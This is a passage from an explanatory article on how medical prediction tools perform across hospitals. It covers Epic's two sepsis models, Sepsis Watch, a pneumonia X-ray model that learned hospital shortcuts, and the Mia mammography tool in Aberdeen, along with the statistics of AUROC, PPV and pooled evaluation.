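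The hospitals' AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, which is wide enough to matter. A high $I^2$ alone would not show this, because very large samples could push $I^2$ close to 100% even if every hospital's AUROC lay between 0.64 and 0.66.

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUROC runs from 0.61 to 0.70. It describes how precisely the studies locate the average. Five of the eleven results fall outside it, and adding more hospitals would narrow the interval without making the hospitals any more alike. A hospital that wants to know what it might find needs a prediction interval instead:

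$$\hat{\mu} \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the average, and $t$ is about 2.26 for eleven results. The eleven AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.063. With that as the estimate of $\tau$, the formula gives an interval from about 0.50 to 0.80. At the next hospital, the model might do no better than guessing, or it might perform as well as Epic advertised.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the eleven results come from only two sources, the nine-hospital network and Michigan. Michigan's two studies cover overlapping periods, so many stays are counted twice in the average. Patel and colleagues also excluded preprints and studies without an AUROC, which leaves out the Colorado and Houston tests.

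Later results covered a wider range than the confidence interval. When four health systems moved to Epic's second version of the model, they kept the first one running silently. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. These systems included emergency department patients and used a different definition of sepsis, which may partly explain the higher scores.

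In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded to the meta-analysis by saying that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt some of the current ones to their own data. That is true, but by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

### Sepsis Watch

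Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, seems to have generalized much better. Duke trained it on its own hospital records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it at Summa Health in Ohio on 205,005 emergency department encounters from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four departments.

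The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* gives more detail for each department. The last column of the table shows the share of sepsis cases the model would catch if each department set its threshold so that one alert in five was correct.

| Emergency department | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity at a PPV of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 0.252 | 76.2% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 0.248 | 70.9% |
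| Green (no hospital attached) | 0.960 | 0.177 | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 0.928 | 0.216 | 61.2% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would give an AUPRC close to the prevalence, which was 3.4% across Summa. Green has the best AUROC and the worst AUPRC, and at a PPV of 20% the model would miss nearly three quarters of Green's sepsis cases. Valan and colleagues describe the variation between departments as small, which is true of the AUROC but not of the alerts staff would receive.

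The four departments are also weak evidence about hospitals in general. They belong to one health system in one part of Ohio and may share laboratories, record-keeping habits and treatment rules, so their results are closer to one test than to four. The team, which included people from Duke, worked from past records and used a sepsis definition that Duke had developed earlier. That definition requires a blood culture order, so a patient whose doctors never suspected an infection could not count as a missed case.

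A sepsis model may find it easier to score well in emergency departments than on hospital wards. Many emergency patients have sprains or minor cuts, and a model can easily rank them below a patient with sepsis. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 98 AI models, found a pooled AUROC of 0.87, with an $I^2$ of 99.94%. Sepsis Watch scored above that average, but its lead over the 0.63 that Epic's model scored on inpatients in Michigan is much larger.

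A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. Valan and colleagues did not do this because they had no access to Epic's model, and getting access would have required another contract and possibly more money.

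## Epic's second sepsis model: four health systems test without exchanging records

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 the company counted 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, using it. In February 2026 Wong and colleagues published the first test of the new version across several health systems. It covered 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) in Portland, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each system analysed its own records and shared no patient data with the others. All four followed the same protocol, which makes their results much easier to compare than those from the scattered tests of the first version. The sites still differed in several ways, some of them large enough to change which site appears to have the best model.

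### A model that each hospital retrains

The first version was a single formula with fixed weights, while the second is a gradient-boosted tree model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient's record, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain level, that leads to a number. Training builds one small tree, measures its errors, builds another tree to correct them, and repeats this many times. The model adds up the trees' numbers to produce a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. Trees can represent combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as a fast heart rate that matters more when the white cell count is also high.

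Hospitals can also retrain the new model on their own past patients, which Epic calls localization. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe localization at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The health system matched each input to the corresponding item in its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

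All four health systems in the February study retrained the model before they switched it on, so they tested four different models with the same name and design.

### What the protocol fixed

The sites agreed to use Sepsis-3, a common research definition of sepsis. A patient met it if staff took a culture of blood or another body fluid, gave at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time, and recorded that the patient's score on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure, had worsened by at least two points. Each site discarded any score the model produced after the patient met the definition, so late alerts could not count as successes.

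The sites also agreed to set the threshold at the score where the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases, and to report the other measures at that score. With sensitivity fixed, a site could not get a higher PPV just because the model missed a larger share of its cases. That might have happened in earlier studies, which used thresholds of 5 or 6 and got different sensitivities.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
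|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 academic | 1 academic | 6 academic and community | 1 safety-net |
| Period | Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | Aug 2023 to Feb 2025 | Aug to Sept 2024 | Oct 2023 to Oct 2024 |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
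| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that serves many poorer patients, had the best AUROC and specificity, but a higher share of alerts were correct at OHSU and Emory.

The protocol did not set common dates for data collection. Michigan's data cover one winter and Emory's cover two summer months, while the other two sites collected data for more than a year. Winter infections could, for example, make it harder to tell sepsis from influenza, but readers cannot check this from the published figures.

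### The same score at different hospitals

If each site set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, a score of 20 would raise an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluating the new model. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other sites. A hospital cannot use another's threshold, even though both run "version 2" and both use a scale from 0 to 100.

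Retraining probably explains part of the gap, because the retrained trees produce scores on a different scale at each site. Differences between the sites' patients would also shift the scores. Wong and colleagues could not separate the two causes because no site tested the model without retraining.

In its response to the meta-analysis, Epic told TechTarget that the current sepsis model has localization "designed to address the site-level variability" and cited the four-system study. That study found good AUROCs after retraining, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from retraining, and the AUROCs still differed by 0.10 between sites.

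Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without retraining at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area and got a patient-level AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the four retrained results. This is weak evidence against retraining, because they used different rules for identifying sepsis and for choosing which scores to count.

### More sepsis, better alerts

The PPVs in the table depend on how common sepsis is at each hospital as well as on how accurate the model is. To see how strongly prevalence affects PPV, suppose a model with Michigan's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 83% scores 10,000 patients.

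If 4.1% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, the model flags 246 of the 410 cases. It also flags 17% of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, or about 1,630. The PPV is 246 out of 1,876, or 13%.

If 1.8% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, the rate at MetroHealth, the model flags 108 of the 180 cases and about 1,669 of the 9,820 other patients. The PPV is 108 out of 1,777, or 6%.

At OHSU's rate of 6.4%, the same calculation gives a PPV of about 19%. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity at all four health systems would thus have a PPV ranging from 6% to 19%.

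If sepsis affected 4% of patients everywhere, the reported specificities would give PPVs of roughly 13% at Michigan, 17% at OHSU, 29% at Emory and 38% at MetroHealth. MetroHealth would move from third to first in PPV, and OHSU from first to third. MetroHealth's figure could be off by a few points because the published specificities are rounded.

Anyone can make this adjustment from the published table, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same if the sepsis rate changed. The nine-hospital results for the first version cast doubt on that. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing the four models, but they do not predict how MetroHealth's model would perform at OHSU.

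### Patients who became septic in the first hour

Epic found that the model's scores were erratic in the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count had not come back, and it advised hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, because these patients never had a usable score.

The same rule removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and run the test, so which patients entered the study depended partly on laboratory speed.

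Leaving these patients out is reasonable for judging how well the model forecasts sepsis, since sepsis that has already happened can't be forecast. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model wants to know what share of all its sepsis cases the model will catch, so the excluded patients count as missed. Michigan kept 1,345 cases, which means it excluded about 580. Counting those as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The same calculation gives about 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at OHSU and 54% at Emory.

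Four sites with identical sensitivity by design therefore differ by 12 points once the missing patients are back in the count.

### Short visits raise the AUROC

The median visit length also varied by site, from about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth to 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours at OHSU. The two sites with the shortest median visits had the highest AUROCs.

The results from Mass General Brigham suggest why. Dutta and colleagues tested their retrained model there on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC was 0.92 among the roughly two thirds of patients who went home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among those admitted to hospital from it. Much of the overall figure comes from easy comparisons with minor cases, which doctors can make without software.

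A hospital can therefore raise its AUROC by including more minor visits, even if the model is no better for patients on its wards. This may have happened unintentionally at Emory and MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model is better at spotting infections that began before the patient arrived than those that develop in hospital. They note that 72% of Emory's sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. They did not report separate results for emergency departments, wards and intensive care, which would have helped test these explanations. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

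### The first version as a yardstick

Because the four systems kept the first version running silently after the switch, both versions scored the same patients.

The first version used the same weights at all four sites, but its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. The sepsis definition, exclusions and scoring method were also the same, so the differences must come mostly from the hospitals' patients, record-keeping, and speed of testing and treatment.

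The second version's AUROC varied less, from 0.82 to 0.92. That fits Epic's argument that retraining evens out the differences between hospitals. But the new version also has a different structure, and a better model's AUROC has less room to vary because it cannot exceed 1.

Comparing the two versions within one hospital avoids most of these problems. If Michigan's patients are hard to rank or its laboratory is slow, both models are affected. Wong and colleagues found that the second version did better on every measure, at every threshold and at all four sites. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of the second version at one hospital with the first at another. A hospital choosing between two tools can run the same kind of test without anyone else's records.

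The comparison favours the new version in one way, because its alerts were shown to clinicians while the first version's were hidden. If the new model raises an alert for a patient who is not septic, a cautious doctor may order cultures and antibiotics. If the patient's organ function also happens to worsen, the patient meets the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. The first version's hidden alerts could not prompt treatment, so its false alarms could not become correct predictions this way.

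Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk but doubt that it was large. The sepsis rate at each site stayed in line with past years after the switch, and staff were already used to sepsis alerts. Running both models silently would have been cleaner, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Mass General Brigham and Tufts provide some further reassurance, because they ran the second version silently, so its alerts could not influence the doctors, and it still had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86.

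The new version also seems less dependent than the first on doctors having already spotted the problem. Wong and colleagues ran a test like that of Kamran and colleagues, moving the cut-off time back to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model caught a case, its alert came before the doctors acted by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan.

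The evidence from Mass General Brigham is less clear. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model's performance held up before treatment, and it did when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors order that test when they are worried, so the model's scores may still partly reflect their suspicions.

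### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. They ran the model silently from March to August 2024 without changing it.

Besides Sepsis-3, on which they had trained the model, they used two definitions from American authorities. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge the quality of hospitals' care, combines signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, with organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC uses to track sepsis nationally, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ damage.

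| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 with the definition of sepsis alone, almost as much as it varied between the four health systems in the other study. The same software, run on the same patients, could look better than MetroHealth's model if a hospital reported 0.94 under SEP-1, and worse than Emory's if it reported 0.85 under the CDC's definition.

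The differences may be partly due to timing. The CDC's definition dates the start of sepsis earliest, which leaves the model the least time to raise its score, and SEP-1 dates it latest. SEP-1 also relies on vital signs, which are among the model's inputs, so it may pick out patients who are easy for the model to identify.

The model's AUPRC is highest for Sepsis-3, but AUPRC depends on the share of patients with sepsis, which differs between definitions. The AUPRC is about 13 times that share for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event, so by this measure SEP-1 again ranks first.

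This makes it hard to measure progress over time. The first version had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan test, which, according to Dutta and colleagues, used a sepsis definition based on SEP-1. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan under Sepsis-3. Because the model, the definition and the patients all changed between the two tests, only running both versions on the same patients with the same definition can show how much the model contributed.

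Tuttle and colleagues say they used Sepsis-3, but they measured organ failure with qSOFA, a quick bedside check of breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Wong and colleagues used the full SOFA scale, which also includes laboratory results. Hospitals that want comparable results need to share the database query that labels the patients, not just the name of the definition.

### Counting patients or counting scores

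The model scores a hospital patient about 96 times a day. Researchers can judge it once per patient, by checking whether any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or once per score, by checking whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. The two methods can give very different results from the same data.

Tuttle and colleagues tried both counts on 31,951 hospital visits at Tufts, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. For the count by patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. For the count by score, they started two hours after admission. Every hour, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

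| Tufts, threshold of 25 | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted by patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Counted by score | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Suppose a patient becomes septic 30 hours after arriving and the model scores them above the threshold the whole time. Counting by patient gives one correct alert, while counting by score with an eight-hour limit gives 88 false alarms followed by 32 correct scores. The count by score is closer to what the nurse sees, unless the hospital mutes repeated alerts.

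Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient makes the model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home early. Half of them left Tufts within 4.7 hours, which gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm, while half of the patients with sepsis stayed longer than 6.8 days. The method also ignores false alarms that septic patients set off well before their illness began. But it can also make the model look worse, because it uses the highest score from the whole visit for patients without sepsis, even if they stay for weeks.

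Tufts also counted by score in an unusually strict way. Mass General Brigham got an AUROC of 0.84 when it counted by score with the same eight-hour limit, and the four systems got 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour limit. Some of the gap between Tufts and the others may be due to retraining, which Tufts had not done. Some is probably due to how Tufts averaged its results, because it compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay and left out the first two hours, when sick new arrivals are easiest to tell apart from the rest. The different methods of counting by score therefore do not produce comparable numbers.

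The choice also changes how the hospitals rank in the four-system study. Emory's AUROC is higher than OHSU's when counted by patient (0.90 versus 0.85), but lower when counted by score with sepsis at any later point in the stay as the outcome (0.76 versus 0.79). When only sepsis within four hours counted, staff would have had to respond to 24 alerts to find one case at Emory, 43 at MetroHealth, 60 at OHSU and 69 at Michigan.

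Muting repeat alerts does not solve the problem. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct stayed low. At Tufts, a similar rule lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert.

### Why averaging the four AUROCs does not work

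The four sites' AUROCs average 0.87 if each site counts equally and 0.89 if larger sites count for more. Neither average is the AUROC that the researchers would have got by pooling the records of all 227,091 encounters.

Pooling the records creates new pairs of patients to compare, such as a Michigan patient with sepsis and a MetroHealth patient without it. The pooled AUROC is

$$A = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{P_i N_j}{P N} A_{ij}$$

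where $P_i$ is the number of patients with sepsis at site $i$, $N_j$ is the number without it at site $j$, and $P$ and $N$ are the totals. $A_{ij}$ is the chance that a random patient with sepsis at site $i$ scores higher than a random patient without it at site $j$. The four published AUROCs are the terms in which $i$ and $j$ are the same site. From the published patient numbers, those terms cover only about 25% of the pairs. The other 75% involve patients at two different sites, and no site can work them out from its own records.

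The invented example below shows how much these pairs can matter. Two hospitals each have 10 patients with sepsis and 90 without. Their models are equally good, but hospital B's gives everyone higher scores.

| Score | A, sepsis | A, no sepsis | B, sepsis | B, no sepsis | Both, sepsis | Both, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 to 39 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 81 | 10 | 90 |
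| Under 20 | 2 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 81 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | | 0.85 | | 0.76 | |

Each hospital has an AUROC of 0.85, so any average is also 0.85. The AUROC of the combined patients is 0.76, because most of hospital A's septic patients score no higher than hospital B's healthy ones. Combining patients from the four health systems would probably also give an AUROC below the average, since the score threshold that catches 60% of cases is 14 at one system and 37 at another.

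The pooled figure can also be higher than the average. If one hospital has sicker patients and the model gives them all higher scores, it will tend to rank pairs of patients from different hospitals correctly, even if it cannot rank patients within either hospital.

These averages can be unstable in real data. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) studied a model that predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients at 35 European centres. The model's c-index, a measure similar to the AUROC, was 0.80 for all patients together. The averages of the centres' own c-indexes ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, depending on how much weight each centre received.

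Van Klaveren and colleagues argue that when doctors use a model to decide whom to treat, the comparison within each centre is what matters. This is persuasive for sepsis alerts, because a nurse in Cleveland has to choose which patients there to see first, and their rank against patients in Atlanta doesn't affect that choice. For that purpose, four separate AUROCs are more useful than one across all four systems.

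A vendor or regulator might instead want a pooled AUROC, to learn whether one fixed model with one threshold would work across many hospitals. Small hospitals might also want to pool their results because they have too few cases of their own. In more than five months, the two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had only 102 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 and 19 under SEP-1.

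### Sharing counts of scores

Hospitals can calculate the pooled AUROC without pooling their records. Each hospital makes two histograms, which count its patients with and without sepsis in each band of scores. A coordinator adds up each histogram across hospitals and calculates the AUROC from the totals, as in the last two columns of the invented table. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, histograms with 101 counts each give the exact pooled AUROC, while wider bands give an approximation.

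Xu and Cormode (2025) point out in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* that the combined histogram is the same as the one from pooled records, however the patients are spread between sites. This is not true of averaging the sites' curves. In their experiments, about 100 points per curve brought the error in the ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, close to 0.001. The curve of PPV against sensitivity is harder to reproduce when the condition is rare, so a sepsis study would need narrower bands for it.

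The same counts also give the sensitivity, specificity and PPV at any threshold. If a hospital published its two histograms, another hospital could recalculate the results for its own threshold and sepsis rate, which it could not do from a single AUROC.

Counts can still reveal information about patients. With 19 septic patients spread over 101 possible scores, almost every count would be 0 or 1. *DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on an exact ROC curve. Someone who knows the scores and all but one of the diagnoses can try both possible diagnoses for the last patient and see which one reproduces the curve. Few people would have that much information, but a hospital's privacy office may not want to rely on that.

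In Sun and colleagues' method, each site counts its true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at every threshold and adds a little random noise to each count. It then sends the noisy counts to a server, which adds them up and computes the AUROC. Each extra threshold reveals a little more, so a finer curve requires either more noise or less privacy. They tested the method on advertising data with 458,407 test records, and the same noise would distort a count of 19 patients far more.

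*Privacy-preserving AUC computation in distributed machine learning with PHT-meDIC* (de Arruda Botelho, Baykara and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses encryption to compute the exact pooled AUROC, without the noise. It was built for a German platform that sends analyses to hospitals. Each hospital encrypts its diagnoses and disguises its scores in a way that keeps their order. A separate computer then sorts all the patients by disguised score and does the arithmetic on the encrypted diagnoses without being able to read them. The method takes longer as the number of patients grows, and it is secure only if the operator of that computer does not collude with any of the hospitals.

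Another option, secure aggregation, lets the coordinator see only the total of the hospitals' histograms. It protects small hospitals well but hides the differences between sites, which are the main reason for testing a model locally. Hospitals with thousands of cases could keep those differences visible by publishing their own histograms in fairly wide bands.

Adding up the four histograms would be meaningful for Epic's first version, because a score of 6 comes from the same formula everywhere. The second version's total would mix scores from four separately trained models, each with its own scale, so the AUROC would describe a combination that no hospital uses.

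## Two imaging tools: a chest X-ray model and a breast-screening system

Unlike sepsis models, which use test results and vital signs, imaging tools use pictures that carry traces of the machines that took them. In a 2018 study, those traces helped a chest X-ray model score well at the hospitals whose images it was trained on, but not elsewhere. At a breast-screening service in Aberdeen, a software update on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the number of women an AI tool would have called back for more tests, although the tool had not changed.

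### Pneumonia scores at home and away

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues asked whether a model trained at one hospital would work at another. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

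The researchers trained a neural network on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images, and both together. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing and used none of those patients' images in training. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia models. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training images | Test patients from the same source | Test patients from the other hospital | Indiana |
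|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

Every model did worse on X-rays from hospitals where it had not been trained. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the drops there for the two models trained at a single hospital could be due to chance. Some of the other drops may come from the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. At Mount Sinai, the software counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

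The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 among the NIH's, about the same as the single-hospital models. It looks like the best of the three only when the two hospitals' patients are pooled. As can happen with pooled sepsis scores, the gain came from pairs of patients at different hospitals, because pneumonia appeared on 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1% of the NIH ones.

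A ranking that ignores the image and uses only the hospital's name has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

where $p$ is the share of X-rays with pneumonia that came from Mount Sinai, and $q$ is the share of X-rays without pneumonia that did. In the test set $p$ was about 92% and $q$ about 20%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this ranking and got 0.861, which beats both single-hospital models on their home patients.

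### Could the model recognise the hospital?

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The network also used clues elsewhere, as most regions of the NIH images led it to predict the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

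A network can recognise the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia model was doing so. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
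|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict disease, the model scored the same in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As disease cases were split more unevenly between the training hospitals, its scores there rose, but its Indiana scores did not. Whether the model got worse in Indiana is less certain, because the confidence intervals for those scores are wide and overlap. This experiment is still the best evidence in the study, because only the split between hospitals changed.

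### Why a test at the same hospital misses the problem

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a skin cancer model that was more likely to classify a mole as malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

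Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error between its prediction for each image and the label. The model learns to use any feature that reduces this error, whether it is a shadow on the lung or the make of the X-ray machine. The developer then tests the model on patients it has not seen, but they were imaged on the same machines in the same departments. An irrelevant feature such as the make of the machine therefore predicts disease as well for them as it did in training.

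Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays with a portable machine, because the patients are too ill to leave the ward, and 200 of them show pneumonia. It takes another 500 on a fixed machine, and 25 show pneumonia. A model that only recognises which machine was used has an AUROC of 0.75. If it flags every portable X-ray, its sensitivity is 89%. A bigger random sample from the same hospital would give about the same figures with narrower confidence intervals, and they would be correct for that hospital.

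The hospital could find the flaw in this model by scoring each machine's patients separately, since the AUROC would then be 0.5 on both, but it would first have to suspect that the model was relying on the machine. At Mount Sinai, a network separated X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model trained and used only at Mount Sinai could still have used the department as a shortcut. Retraining a model at each hospital, as Epic's customers do with its second sepsis model, does not remove this risk.

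### Newer chest X-ray models

Later work has found the same weakness in newer models, and one recent test suggests that thresholds transfer to new hospitals even less well than rankings do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH collection and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because radiologists there had labelled the images more carefully.

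However, at the thresholds set on NIH images, the same network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% at the NIH to under 1% at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have switched on a tool that missed nearly every case.

Saliency maps are heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced the result, and radiologists might use them to look for such errors. In the Stanford images, the hottest point fell in the right place for at most 58% of findings, compared with 89% for radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues also measured how far each map concentrated on the chest, but this added almost nothing to the model's own confidence as a warning of errors. For one network, maps that concentrated more on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the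 NIH and fewer in Hanoi.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports that a tuberculosis model was almost perfect on held-out images from its own source but much less accurate on two outside collections. Models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports also retain clues to an image's source, as Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* The dataset did not record the hospital, so they used labels from its file structure instead. The methods that removed the most source information also reduced the model's usefulness the most.

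A more promising approach changes the training images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a single disease to an existing X-ray, which breaks the usual link between the disease and its surroundings. Training on these images removed most of the shortcuts tested, but the model still reported pneumonia too often when the software had added a lung mass. On images from other hospitals, the model did worse than models trained on far more patients.

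### Mammograms in Aberdeen

The UK invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers examine each one, and the service recalls a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial AI tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on the past mammograms of 55,916 women screened by NHS Grampian between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1.

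The records stayed in a secure system, where Kheiron ran Mia without seeing which women had cancer. University analysts compared the scores with the outcomes in an area that Kheiron could not enter.

Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but at Kheiron's standard threshold of 0.1117 it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Kheiron had prepared Mia for several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model. Aberdeen's five machines were a newer Hologic model, on which nobody had tested Mia.

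The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of 16,204 screens to set a local threshold, and it proposed 0.2938. The monthly results showed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. Information stored with the images showed that each jump followed an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% with the old software and 24% to 39% with the new, while the first human reader's rate hardly changed. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe the upgrade as a change in sharpness that people could hardly see.

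Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. Few women with cancer had been screened since the upgrade, so the researchers supplied 35 extra cases from one machine. The table shows the results for 45,444 women whose screens Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Mia, standard threshold | Mia, reset thresholds | First human reader |
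|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers found, out of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| PPV | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

Resetting the thresholds would have avoided recalling about 16,000 women but missed 21 more cancers. Mia would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, so it makes more sense as an aid to human readers than as a replacement. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screening rounds after a clear result.

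The results of a test on images from before the upgrade would have been accurate only until the day each machine changed. The AUROC of 0.95 would have been little help in detecting this, because it covers the whole period, including the months when Mia would have recalled a third of the women.

### The live study

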